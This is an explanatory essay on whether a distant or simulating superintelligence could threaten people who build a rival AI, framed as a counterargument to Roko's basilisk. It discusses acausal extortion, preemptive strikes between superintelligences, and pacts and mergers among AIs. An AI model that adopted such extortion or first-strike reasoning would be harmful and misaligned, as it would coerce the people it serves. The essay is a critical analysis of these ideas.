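# Could a superintelligence elsewhere in the universe threaten those who build a rival AI?

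## What is the argument, and what is it a reply to?

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment from 2010 about a future superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every domain. The AI would punish people who knew it might come to exist and did not help create it. Popular retellings present the story as a reason to help build such an AI, to avoid being punished later.

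A counterargument involves a superintelligence that did not originate on Earth. It might be far away in our universe, in another universe, or running a simulation that contains us, and nobody has detected it. It might not want competitors, and it might punish people who build one. Anyone who would obey the first AI out of fear then has a similar reason to fear the second, which demands the opposite. Both stories involve a threat, which is a policy of harming someone unless they comply, adopted to change what they do. The first is a pro-building threat and the second is an anti-building threat.

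### Roko's argument

The original argument appeared on LessWrong, a community blog founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. On 23 July 2010 Roko, a prolific user, published a post there about people who give money to reduce existential risks, such as human extinction. Yudkowsky's research institute hoped to see a "friendly" superintelligence built, and Yudkowsky had proposed that such an AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Roko feared that an AI with that goal might have committed itself in advance to punishing every potential donor who knew about existential risks and gave less than their whole disposable income. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* is hostile to LessWrong but reproduces the central passage of the post.

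Without the local detail, the reasoning has five steps.

1. A superintelligence may come to exist, and it will prefer to have come to exist sooner.
2. People who live before it can foresee that it might exist, and can reason about what it would do.
3. If they expect it to punish those who knew and did not help, some of them will help more.
4. A policy of punishing non-helpers therefore serves the AI's aims, so the AI may adopt one.
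5. Anyone who has followed the reasoning this far has a selfish reason to help.

In Roko's version, the motive in step 1 is benevolence. More than 150,000 people die every day, and a friendly AI that arrived earlier could save some of them. The name "basilisk" comes from step 5. A basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, and here the danger falls only on people who have come across the idea.

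The AI could punish a simulation of a person long after that person had died. The threat would influence the person while they were alive only if they cared about the simulation's fate as they cared about their own.

### Why an agent might punish the past

Step 4 looks like a plain mistake. Once the AI exists, hurting people for their earlier failures uses up resources and cannot make the AI exist any sooner. Roko's reply depended on a dispute about rational choice that the prisoner's dilemma illustrates.

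In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10. If both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Now suppose the players are exact copies of each other, certain to make the same choice.

Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose an act by what it causes. My choice does not cause my copy's choice, so under this theory I should treat the copy's move as settled and choose what earns me the most given that move. If the copy cooperates, defecting earns me $15 instead of $10. If the copy defects, defecting earns me $1 instead of nothing. So I defect, my copy reasons the same way, and we each leave with $1.

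Logical decision theories, such as Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, Wei Dai's updateless decision theory and functional decision theory, recommend a different choice. Under these theories, an agent also considers non-causal links between its decision procedure and the world, including other agents' predictions of that procedure. My copy and I run the same procedure, so we make the same choice. We each get $10 if we both cooperate and $1 if neither of us does, so cooperating is better. Causal decision theory remains the most popular theory among decision theorists, though many find its advice in this game hard to accept.

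This kind of influence is called acausal because no signal passes between the agents. It works through their models of each other, or through similarity in how they decide. Roko extended the idea from cooperation to threats. Suppose Alice lives now, Bob will exist later, and Alice has an exact copy of Bob's program. Bob would like Alice to leave him a large sum of money. If Bob follows causal decision theory, Alice can see from his program that he will never bother to punish her for not paying, because by then he can't change her choice. If he follows a logical decision theory, he may reason that her prediction depends on what his program does, and that a program that punishes people who don't pay will receive more money. If Alice is certain that Bob will exist, she then seems to have a reason to pay.

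Yudkowsky replied that nobody on Earth knows a future AI the way Alice knows Bob, and that a sensible agent would ignore such threats anyway.

### What Roko concluded, and what readers made of it

Roko wanted the institute to replace coherent extrapolated volition with a design that could not punish the people working to reduce existential risk. He did not want anyone to obey the AI. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Bensinger (2015) recounts a commenter's objection that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates and no extra donations. Roko agreed and said he was on the side of the mob.

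Bensinger attributes the later confusion to the fact that someone who asserts "if P, then Q" may be arguing for Q, or may find Q unacceptable and be arguing against P. Roko was doing the latter, arguing that we should not build this kind of AI because it would torture its own supporters. Many retellings turned this into a demand for money, although Bensinger notes that they never cited anyone who had used the argument to ask for it. Roko did offer nervous donors a way to escape the threat: buy a lottery ticket and commit to giving away the winnings. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, some version of the buyer wins and donates the money.

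Yudkowsky responded furiously in a comment, which the anthropologist Beth Singler, in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, dates to 24 July. He deleted the post within hours and banned the subject from LessWrong. The ban lasted until October 2015 and persuaded many outsiders that the site's users believed the argument.

Most of the evidence suggests that LessWrong users did not accept Roko's argument. According to Bensinger, other commenters promptly rejected his reasoning, both as a reason to support AI safety work and as a reason to oppose it. A 2016 survey of LessWrong's scattered readership, reprinted by RationalWiki, asked whether people had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk. Of 1,606 respondents, 1,275 (79.4%) said no, 142 said yes, and 189 said yes but only because they worried about everything. The respondents selected themselves, and people can be anxious about an argument without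 accepting it, so the survey is weak evidence about belief, but later posts are consistent with it. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), the LessWrong user Raemon was "pretty confident" that threats like this do not work on humans. Even *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a dissenting post, acknowledges that the site appears to have reached a consensus against the idea.

The counterargument is a reply to a pattern of reasoning rather than to a widely held doctrine. In this pattern, someone imagines a powerful mind, works out what it would want, and changes their plans out of fear of it.

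### The counterargument

The anti-building version follows the same five steps.

1. A superintelligence may already exist elsewhere, and it will prefer not to have competitors.
2. People on Earth can foresee that it might exist, and can reason about what it would do.
3. If they expect it to harm those who help to build a rival, some of them will hold back.
4. A policy of harming builders therefore serves the distant superintelligence's aims, so if it has the power to harm them, it may adopt one.
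5. Anyone who has followed the reasoning this far has a selfish reason not to build.

The two arguments match closely, but their differences do not all favour the same side. Roko's AI exists only if somebody builds it, so humanity could escape its threat by never doing so, as Roko himself advised, whereas the existence of a distant superintelligence does not depend on what humans do. Obeying the distant one would also be much easier, because it asks people to refrain from something that most of them were never going to do, while Roko's AI wants a donor's entire disposable income. But the counterargument has to show that the distant superintelligence could carry out its threat, which the original argument can almost take for granted. An AI built on Earth would be well placed to act here and to study the records that people leave behind, but a distant one would have to reach us or simulate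 us from wherever it is.

The full counterargument has no recognised author, but parts of it have appeared separately. The earliest may be in the original discussion, where, according to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky remarked that one could postulate an opposing AI just as reasonably as Roko had postulated his. The same article adds its own version, in which someone who cooperates with AI "A" for fear of hell might be sent there by AI "B" instead. Neither passage explains where the opposing AI comes from or why it objects. Much later, according to *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, the LessWrong user Interstice made a similar point about the many AIs that humans might build, each of which would have an incentive to punish people who gave in to another. Those rivals belong to Earth's own future, whereas the counterargument concerns one that already exists elsewhere in the universe.

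That older rival appears in Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, written in about 2012 and reposted in 2017. A newly built AI wakes more than two billion years ago and infers that it is almost certainly not the first. It reasons that an older superintelligence would regard it as a nuisance and a likely competitor. It then negotiates with an imagined model of that older mind, and they agree to a pact under which superintelligences spare weaker ones, along with the biological civilizations that might build new ones. The story includes the motive in step 1 but reaches the opposite result. A reader, Loquat, objected in the comments that an AI that already exists has nothing to gain from protecting its possible successors, and might as well make peace with existing AIs while conquering any aliens who have not yet built one. Loquat's version is closer to the counterargument,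 which needs a being that tries to deter potential builders rather than conquer them.

In another variant, the AI itself faces the threat. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* suggested that blackmailers would be the agents most afraid of future blackmail, so an AI that punishes others would be busy placating a more powerful agent that might punish it.

### A serious hypothesis or a parody

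Someone could put the five steps forward for either of two purposes, and the purpose changes what would count as a refutation.

Read as a serious hypothesis, the counterargument is that there is some real chance that a distant superintelligence will punish people who build it a rival, and that this chance is a reason not to build one. Each of these claims needs separate support. Some related ideas do have serious advocates. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) argues that the preferences of a "cosmic host", the entity or entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale of existence, may matter greatly for how humans develop AI. He concludes that we may have reason to create a superintelligence that respects cosmic norms, rather than to create none. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum,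 considers the possibility that aliens already watch us in secret and judges that they would be unlikely to permit an AI that could consume the galaxy. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* treats distant superintelligences as a problem for AI design, because they might manipulate an AI on Earth that tried to work out its most probable surroundings, though a commenter there found this worry "really unconcerning".

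None of these sources describes a threat aimed at humans who build AI, and the existence of a dangerous alien AI would not by itself imply one. The discussion paper *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats an alien AI as a physical danger to humanity. An opinion piece in the Daily Maverick (2024), a South African news outlet, considers the same danger and recommends continuing AI development, since a halt might leave humanity defenceless. A hostile alien superintelligence could be a reason to build AI for defence as easily as a reason not to build it. It favours not building only if it would single out builders for harm and spare those who refrain.

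The counterargument can be read as a parody, meant to show that anyone persuaded by Roko's five steps should be about equally persuaded by the other five. The two conclusions conflict, so we cannot use reasoning of this form to decide what to do. Philosophers object to Pascal's wager in the same way when they point out that other gods might punish people for taking it. Someone who offers the parody is not claiming that a distant superintelligence exists, and can admit that the idea is far-fetched, provided that Roko's AI is not much more plausible.

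A relevant difference between the two cases would defeat the parody, and *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* offers a candidate. The basilisk would originate on our own planet, perhaps within decades, and would have a causal connection to the people it threatens, which makes it less arbitrary than the punishers of Pascal-style arguments. This is a fair point about probability, but it doesn't repair step 4. If a distant superintelligence cannot threaten us because we know too little about how it decides, the same ignorance protects us from an AI that nobody has yet designed. The parodist would welcome that result, since it would defeat the argument for the serious hypothesis.

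Taken seriously, the counterargument depends on four conditions. A distant superintelligence has to exist and have some means of harming people here. It has to object to rivals and choose to threaten their builders, rather than ignore the rivals or stop them directly. The threat has to work, which means its targets must be able to anticipate it, have reason to believe it, and not do better by refusing to give in. Finally, all this has to have a probability that a person can act on, after allowing for any threats that favor the opposite choice.

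## Could such a superintelligence exist, and could it reach us?

Bostrom thinks that a cosmic host probably exists, partly because there are so many ways it could. Our universe may be infinite, or at least large enough that other advanced civilizations have probably arisen in it. Some theories of inflation, a very rapid expansion at the start of our universe, predict a vast number of other universes, and string theory seems to allow them. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics adds branches of reality. We may also be living in a computer simulation, in which case somebody is running it. Bostrom also includes gods and superintelligences that humans will build later, although the counterargument applies only to a being that did not originate on Earth.

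A being could exist and still be unable to affect us. Bostrom distinguishes between regions that a cosmic host controls and regions that it can influence only indirectly. If intelligent life is sparse, some parts of the universe may be physically out of reach for every member of the host. The host might still influence people there if they care about what happens in the places it controls. For example, suppose someone on Earth wants strangers in a distant galaxy to flourish. A being that rules that galaxy could treat the strangers well or badly based on its best guess about how the person on Earth behaves, and the person might behave differently as a result. This influence is acausal, whereas physical harm requires contact and so depends on where the being is.

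### How common are advanced civilizations?

The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the enormous number of planets and the absence of any sign of other civilizations. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues at lunch in 1950 where everybody was. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) sets out the case for expecting others to exist. If life is common, and technology usually takes about as long to develop as it did on Earth, technological entities should be common too. They might not be biological, and on average they would have a 2.5-billion-year head start on us.

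Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, trace this expectation to a mistake about uncertainty. Researchers usually estimate the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy, N, with the Drake equation:

N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R\* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. f_l is the fraction of habitable planets where life begins, and f_i is the fraction of those where it becomes intelligent. f_c is the fraction of the resulting civilizations that we could detect, and L is the average number of years they stay detectable. People tend to put in one best guess for each factor, as if they knew its value.

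A toy example shows how this can mislead. Suppose that nine factors determine the chance of a civilization arising at a given star, and that each could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so multiplying the guesses gives one civilization per billion stars. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilizations and have almost no chance of being empty. But if we instead draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny.

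The real uncertainty is far greater, mostly because nobody knows how easily life begins. Sandberg and colleagues let the rate at which life begins vary over many tens of orders of magnitude, and found a 52% chance that we are alone in our galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. When they instead drew every factor from other researchers' published estimates, the figures were 30% and 10%. The results depend heavily on one's view of the origin of life, and our own existence does little to settle that question. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) points out that if the Drake equation covers only civilizations other than ours, even odds below one in 10²⁴ per habitable planet would fit the evidence.

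Sandberg and colleagues then asked how much our failure to detect aliens should change these figures. Radio silence from 1,000 nearby stars raises the chance that we are alone in the galaxy only from 52% to 53%. The absence of any settlement in our part of the galaxy raises it to 99.6%, and raises the chance that we are alone in the observable universe to 85%.

A newer model also suggests that silence is weak evidence of absence. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) treats each habitable planet as moving at random between four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age" in which it sends and receives signals. Earth's Space Age began about 65 years ago, and we could have received only signals that arrived since then. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median probability that we would have heard from anyone was below 0.42. It was below 0.06 if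 planets typically take as long as Earth did to reach the Space Age.

Expansion would be harder to miss. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) estimates that spreading across the galaxy would take 1 million to 100 million years. The galaxy's disk is about 10 billion years old, so a single old civilization that wanted to expand could have been here long ago. The absence of visible expansion is therefore strong evidence against old, ambitious and conspicuous beings in our galaxy. It is much weaker evidence against beings that stay at home, hide, or spread without leaving obvious marks.

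Some of these quieter possibilities give little reason to expect a distant superintelligence. According to *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026), civilizations that last between about 5,000 and 100,000 years could overlap in time and still never detect one another. A superintelligence, however, might well last much longer. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) favours mundane explanations, including limits on how far technology can develop. If those limits are low enough, the galaxy could contain several civilizations and no superintelligence.

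### Civilizations that expand quickly

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to think that powerful civilizations exist far beyond our galaxy. If advanced life must pass through several very unlikely steps, most of it should appear much later than today, on planets whose stars far outlast the Sun, so humans look surprisingly early. Hanson and colleagues explain this by proposing that "grabby" civilizations, which expand quickly, last a long time and visibly change the regions they hold, will eventually fill the universe. A civilization like ours can arise only in a region they have not yet reached, so it must arise before they get there.

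The model has three parameters. Earth's history gives a rough number of unlikely steps. The rate at which grabby civilizations appear comes from assuming that today is a typical date for one to begin. Their expansion speed comes from the fact that we see none. On these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

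Beings could hold half the universe without our noticing, because a fast enough civilization arrives soon after its own light. If one begins a billion light-years away, its light reaches us after a billion years, ignoring the expansion of space. If it spreads at half the speed of light, it arrives after two billion years, so observers here have a billion years to see it coming. At 90% of the speed of light, they have only about 110 million. Such a fast civilization soon reaches any place from which it is visible, so most observers see no sign of one.

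All of this depends on humans having appeared early, which may not be true if planets around small, long-lived stars cannot support advanced life. Hanson and colleagues reply that ruling out those planets assumes advanced life can arise only by a path close to ours. Their model also needs only a very small number of civilizations to become grabby. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) notes that one ambitious civilization among hundreds of galaxies would be enough to start such an expansion.

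Using the same model, Hanson and colleagues calculate that we should expect even one other civilization to have arisen in our galaxy's past only if more than 10,000 civilizations stay quiet for each one that becomes grabby. Anyone who thinks a superintelligence would usually expand should therefore doubt that a quiet one lives nearby.

### What a being in our galaxy could do

A superintelligence 30 light-years away currently sees Earth as it was in 1996. If somebody here builds a rival AI in 2026, the superintelligence cannot find out until 2056, and its response cannot arrive before 2086, even at the speed of light. Many of the builders will be dead by then. At the star density that Spahn and Teufl use, only about 460 of the galaxy's roughly 300 billion stars are within 30 light-years of Earth.

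A machine already in the solar system would avoid the delay. It could watch us almost as events happened, intercept our communications and act while the builders were still alive. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) describes how such machines might spread. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light would need about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, a trivial amount for an advanced civilization, and could cross the galaxy's disk in about 10 million years. Ivliev expects AI-run expansion to be quiet, with small probes and modest local industry instead of structures large enough to dim a star.

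This is the most favourable case for the counterargument in our own galaxy, but Ivliev does not think we are in it. Quiet probes would take so few resources that an old civilization able to build them would probably have left some near us, and we have found none. Ivliev concludes that no such civilization arose within reach. This is less certain than the absence of giant structures, because nobody has searched the solar system closely enough to rule out a small dormant machine.

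The machine would also have to make its own decisions. If its makers were 5,000 light-years away, it would wait 10,000 years for an answer to any question. The threat would therefore have to come from the machine itself, or from instructions its makers gave it before they knew humans existed.

### The rest of the observable universe

A civilization a billion light-years away would now see Earth as it was about a billion years ago, before there were animals. It will not learn of an AI built in 2026 for about another billion years, and its response will need at least a billion more to arrive. Hanson and colleagues cite an estimate that Earth will remain habitable for complex life for only about 1.1 billion more years, so the response would arrive some 900 million years after Earth stopped being habitable for such life.

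The civilization could set out before it knew about us, as grabby civilizations would. But its expansion would not be a punishment for building an AI, because it would happen whether or not we built one. When the civilization arrived, it might find our AI still running, or it might meet our AI on the way if that had expanded too. It could then fight our AI, but the AI's builders would be long dead, and the civilization could hurt them only by simulating them.

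The expansion of space puts most of the observable universe even further out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light leaving Earth today can eventually reach galaxies now up to 16.5 billion light-years away. The observable universe extends 46.4 billion light-years in every direction, so fewer than 5% of the galaxies we can observe lie within that limit. A being beyond it can never learn of anything we do from now on. A being could see what we do today and send a reply that reaches Earth only if it is now within 8.25 billion light-years, half the 16.5 billion limit. That region makes up about 0.6% of the observable universe's volume.

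These limits assume that the expansion of space will keep accelerating as the standard cosmological model predicts. *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) notes that the conclusions about future signals could change if dark energy, which drives the acceleration, does not stay constant.

### Beyond the observable universe

The universe probably continues well past the part we can see. Nautilus' *Could the Universe Be Finite?* (2023) points out that it would be remarkable if it stopped exactly there, with us at the centre. It might still be finite, but if it is infinite and much the same everywhere, Bostrom expects it to contain infinitely many extremely advanced civilizations. The argument holds even if life begins very rarely, because an event with any fixed chance above zero will happen infinitely often in infinitely many independent trials.

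None of those civilizations can affect us. *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* explains that matter beyond the particle horizon, the greatest distance from which light could have reached us since the universe began, cannot have had any causal influence on us. Over time we could receive light from somewhat farther away, but it would show those regions as they were long ago, and their inhabitants will never see what we are doing now.

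Other universes are at least as isolated. In theories where universes form as separate bubbles, *Causal structures in cosmology* (2016) describes the others as beyond any observational test unless one has collided with ours. Under standard quantum mechanics, the branches of the many-worlds interpretation exchange no signals. Bostrom is also unsure how much these branches add to the case for a cosmic host, because those that contain other civilizations might have so little weight that they should hardly affect our decisions.

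A being in any of these places could neither observe us nor act here. It could still work out what kinds of civilization are likely to exist, perhaps simulate some of them, and then act within its own region.

The counterargument's best evidence that superintelligences exist is the size of the cosmos, but almost all of the cosmos is too far away for them to reach us. A superintelligence that could punish a living person would have to be near one of a few hundred nearby stars or hidden in the solar system, and the evidence for one in either place is very weak. Bostrom's "probably" applies to all possible hosts taken together, so it doesn't show that a superintelligence probably exists among the few with physical access to us.

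### A level above us

A being that was simulating our world would have complete access to it, however large or empty the universe was. Bostrom's case for such a being, in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), starts with the computing power required. He estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations per second, so it could simulate that history using less than a millionth of its capacity for one second.

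A "posthuman" civilization, one that has acquired most of the technology that physics allows, could therefore run enormous numbers of "ancestor-simulations", detailed recreations of people like its own forebears. Bostrom argues that at least one of three things must be true:

1. Almost no civilizations at our level survive to become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilizations are interested in running ancestor-simulations.
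3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

The reasoning follows from a simple formula for the fraction of such people who are simulated:

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

Here f_P is the fraction of civilizations that become posthuman, f_I is the fraction of those interested in running simulations, and N_I is the average number of simulations an interested civilization runs. Suppose one civilization in a thousand becomes posthuman, one in a thousand of those is interested, and each interested one runs a billion simulations. The product of the three is 1,000, so f_sim is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. When N_I is this large, f_sim can be low only if f_P or f_I is extremely small.

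Bostrom then has to connect what is true of most people to what we should believe about ourselves. He uses the example of a genetic sequence with no noticeable effects. If 99.9% of people carry it and you have not been tested, you should be 99.9% confident that you carry it. If 99.9% of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and you have no evidence about which group you are in, you should be equally confident that you are simulated. Other assumptions about how to reason as one observer among many can give different answers.

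A main objection is that simulated people might not be conscious. Bostrom assumes that a computer would produce experiences if it reproduced the processes of a human brain in enough detail, such as at the level of individual synapses. He calls this view widely accepted but admits it is somewhat controversial. If consciousness requires living tissue, a simulation contains no experiences. Anyone who has experiences could then conclude that they are not simulated, however many simulations exist.

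Someone who accepts the assumption about consciousness can still doubt that we are simulated, because the argument doesn't establish which of the three propositions is true. Civilizations might nearly always destroy themselves before becoming posthuman. The second proposition is harder to defend, because it requires that almost every posthuman civilization either has no one with the means and desire to run many simulations or stops those who want to.

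If we are simulated, the simulator could observe far more than any alien could. Bostrom suggests that it could track the beliefs in every human brain, edit those beliefs, or rewind the simulation by a few seconds and run it again. It could therefore know who had helped to build an AI and why. Death would not necessarily protect the builders, because the simulator might be able to continue their lives afterward. The absence of visible alien activity in the sky is no evidence against a simulator, since it would need to simulate distant galaxies only in as much detail as our telescopes could check.

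Bostrom points out in his work on the cosmic host that the purpose of a simulation might require the simulator not to use this power. The argument from ancestor-simulations supports one particular kind of simulator, a civilization that wants to recreate people like its forebears. If such a civilization wants the recreation to be accurate, it has a reason to leave the people who build AI alone.

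## Would it want to prevent rivals, and would it use threats to do so?

The most obvious reason for a superintelligence that could reach us to care what we build is competition for resources. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy, so an AI built on Earth would probably try to acquire them, whatever its designers intended. Any star it used up would be unavailable to others. If it spread for a few million years before meeting an older superintelligence, the older one would face a well-armed rival in space it might otherwise have had to itself.

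The newcomer could also be dangerous. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, calculates how much damage a spacecraft could do by hitting something. One tonne travelling at three-quarters of the speed of light carries as much energy as 11 billion tonnes of TNT, while the world's nuclear stockpile amounts to about 6.5 billion. Anyone who can travel quickly between stars therefore has a weapon of mass destruction, even if they never meant to build one.

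Some goals may also be impossible to reconcile. If one AI wants to fill the universe with life and another wants to keep it empty, sharing the territory would satisfy neither.

All of this favours acting early. American strategists reasoned similarly early in the Cold War. If war had some chance of breaking out each year, it would eventually come, and it would be worse once both sides had better weapons. Korhonen recounts that in 1954 a military study group briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the American mainland. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes two policies that a similar fear could produce among civilizations in space. In a "Dark Forest", civilizations hide from one another. Under the "Berserker" hypothesis, one of them sends out probes to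 neutralize potential enemies in advance. The second policy is close to what the counterargument needs, but a berserker destroys its rivals and so has no need to threaten anyone.

### Why attacking first may be a mistake

Korhonen thinks preventive attacks between civilizations would be rare. A civilization that can live among the stars has little to gain from a single planet, and could get more through trade. A failed attack might leave survivors or witnesses who would become real enemies. A hostile civilization a billion years old would have had time to put automated sentinels in most star systems. Waiting for its victims to develop technology would be "a deeply flawed strategy", but we have developed technology and nothing has attacked us.

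This is good evidence against an old enemy of all life. It is weaker evidence against one that objects only to superintelligence, because humans have not yet built anything it would fear. Korhonen also assumes that a starfaring civilization can safely ignore a species stuck on its own planet, but an AI built by that species might not stay there for long. Stopping the AI would take the least effort just before it became powerful.

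Even then, the attacker and its victim might not be alone. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) models an agent that wants to survive as long as possible and has found another agent nearby. It can attack, collaborate or do neither, but it can never be sure that it has found everyone in the area. An agent it hasn't noticed might punish it for attacking, or help it if it holds back.

Dam first compares two courses of action on the assumption that nobody unseen gets involved. The better one keeps its advantage, whatever else the agent believes, only if the probability that somebody unseen will act is no higher than

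m / (m + a(n − 1))

Here m is the extra survival time that the better course offers if no unseen agent acts, a is the chance of surviving an ordinary period, and n is the number of periods after the first.

Suppose the neighbour is certain to attack in every later period, and each attack has a 99% chance of succeeding. The agent's own strike has a 90% chance of succeeding, and a is also 90%. Over three periods, striking gives the agent an expected 2.63 periods of survival, while doing neither gives it 1.91. The difference is 0.722, so the threshold is 0.722 / (0.722 + 0.9), or about 44.5%. Over two hundred later periods, the threshold falls to 3.9%. A superintelligence that hopes to last for billions of years could therefore rely on the simple case for striking only if it were very confident that nobody else would act, or knew a good deal about what others would do.

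Dam's result doesn't show that striking is wrong above the threshold, since some beliefs about the unseen agents would still favour striking. The result also applies to arguments for peace, because an agent that knows nothing about the others can't assume they will reward restraint.

### Why it might want us to build one

Bostrom suggests that the cosmic host may want us to build superintelligence. If the host can't reach us, it may have very little influence over what happens here. Humans know almost nothing about its norms, often have no motive to follow them, and have little power beyond the surface of one planet. A superintelligence could work out the norms, understand the reasons for complying, and have the power to act on them across a large region of space. It could therefore be far more useful than we are to a host that cares about this region.

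Whether the host would want to prevent a new superintelligence depends largely on what kind it is. One that fully shared the host's aims would be welcome under a very wide range of values, because it would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist. A merely cooperative one could still be a valuable trading partner and help uphold the cosmic order. Bostrom says an antagonistic or quarrelsome one may be undesirable.

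If he is right, a threat against everyone who builds a superintelligence would be poorly targeted, because it would deter careful builders as well as reckless ones and deprive the host of a partner it might want. A threat that served the host's interests would target people who built an uncooperative AI, and perhaps also people who prevented a cooperative one.

Bostrom also considers whether the host would want us to hurry. Delay itself probably matters little to it, since a century is negligible on an astronomical scale. He gives more weight to the chance that a delay becomes permanent, because humanity might go extinct or stagnate before building superintelligence. If a leading developer stops for six months to check its safety measures, its competitors will eventually catch up, which limits how long it can pause. A worldwide moratorium planned for six months is more likely to persist,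 because the agencies enforcing it and public hostility to AI may both grow. Bostrom tentatively concludes that the host would dislike delays that greatly increase the chance that we never build superintelligence.

Delay would also affect the character of the AI, but he calls the direction of this effect "very unclear". More time would probably help researchers with alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its designers intend. But starting earlier might make the first stages of the AI's growth less explosive, which could also help. It is also unclear whether the host would prefer an aligned AI. Humans would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred, so an AI with human values might be easy to bargain with. But failed attempts at alignment might usually produce AIs with the same goal. If such AIs made up most of the host, they might prefer us to fail in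 the same way.

Even an AI with the same goal would not necessarily be an ally. Bostrom gives the example of existing superintelligences that each want a high reward for themselves. They would gain little from another AI that wants a high reward for *itself*.

The argument that the host would welcome a newcomer depends on its members caring about our region and agreeing on what they want there. Bostrom allows that they might work against each other. One might want a trading partner here while another feared another competitor. But he gives a plausible reason for a superintelligence to want us to build one, and the counterargument includes no comparable reason why opposition would be more likely.

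### The older brother's bargain

In Scott Alexander's story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, superintelligences have a pact to spare rivals because each has reason to fear being crushed by an older one, so the pact doesn't require kindness or any interest in trade. Even the oldest has reason for this fear, because it can't know that it is the oldest when it first wakes.

In the story's example, two civilizations are a thousand light-years apart and at about the same stage of development. One of them produces an AI. Either this AI is the first, or the other civilization has produced one within the last thousand years and the news has not yet arrived. Each AI would give up some of its winnings if it proved stronger, in return for surviving if it proved weaker. They can reach this agreement acausally.

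To protect species that have not yet built an AI, the imagined older mind commits itself to destroying any superintelligence that would have wiped out its creators before they could build it. This is a threat, but it is aimed at other AIs and it protects the builders. The same reasoning that seems to produce threats against people who build AI can also produce threats against anyone who stops them. (*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* uses related reasoning to suggest that an AI might spare its own creators.)

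Several readers doubted the bargain in the comments. Loquat objected that an existing AI has nothing to gain from sparing potential rivals, because a species that dies before it builds anything can never take revenge. Enforcing the bargain would also be dangerous, because an AI that had spent its time conquering young civilizations might have more resources than the one trying to punish it.

One possible answer comes from counterfactual mugging, a puzzle Alexander describes in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018). God tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $5. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid after heads. After heads, paying gains you nothing, but before the toss, being someone who would pay is worth almost $500,000 on average. An updateless agent follows the policy that was best before it learned the result, so it pays.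 An updateless AI might spare young species for the same reason, even after learning that it was the strongest AI around. Loquat's objection still holds for an AI that doesn't reason this way, or that doubts whether other AIs could have predicted its policy.

A reader called aphyer raised a different problem. The bargain appeals to an AI that benefits less from each additional star. An AI whose utility is linear in resources, so that twice as many stars are twice as good, would prefer a 50.001% chance of the whole universe to a guaranteed half.

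The damage from war can reverse that preference. *The Hour I First Believed* points out that fighting wastes resources, leaves the winner vulnerable to a third party, and gives the loser a reason to destroy whatever it can't keep. Alexander proposes a "values handshake", in which the two AIs merge into one that pursues both sets of goals in proportion to the AIs' strength. Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of winning a war that would ruin a third of the prize. Fighting would get it 40% of the original prize on average, while merging would get it 60%, so even an AI with linear utility should accept the merger.

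This helps superintelligences that are already strong enough to fight, but not a species that has yet to build one, because conquering that species would take almost no resources and almost always succeed. Only the updateless part of the bargain protects the builders, and it depends more than the other parts on how an alien mind makes decisions.

Another commenter, Eponymous, observed that an AI born very early in the universe's history has good reason to think it is older than any AI it will meet, so it has less need for insurance. The oldest superintelligences would be the most powerful and the least likely to join. A reader, KT, added that AIs with opposite values might choose war over any compromise.

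Andrew Critch defends a broader kind of restraint in *Acausal normalcy* (2023). He argues that civilizations with no contact could still work out which rules most of them would accept. One likely rule is respect for boundaries, a version of which would require aliens to get our consent before visiting Earth. Most species want to go on existing, so they would be unlikely to support a rule against their own existence. Critch thinks this kind of reasoning is a better guide to distant minds than stories about one particular basilisk.

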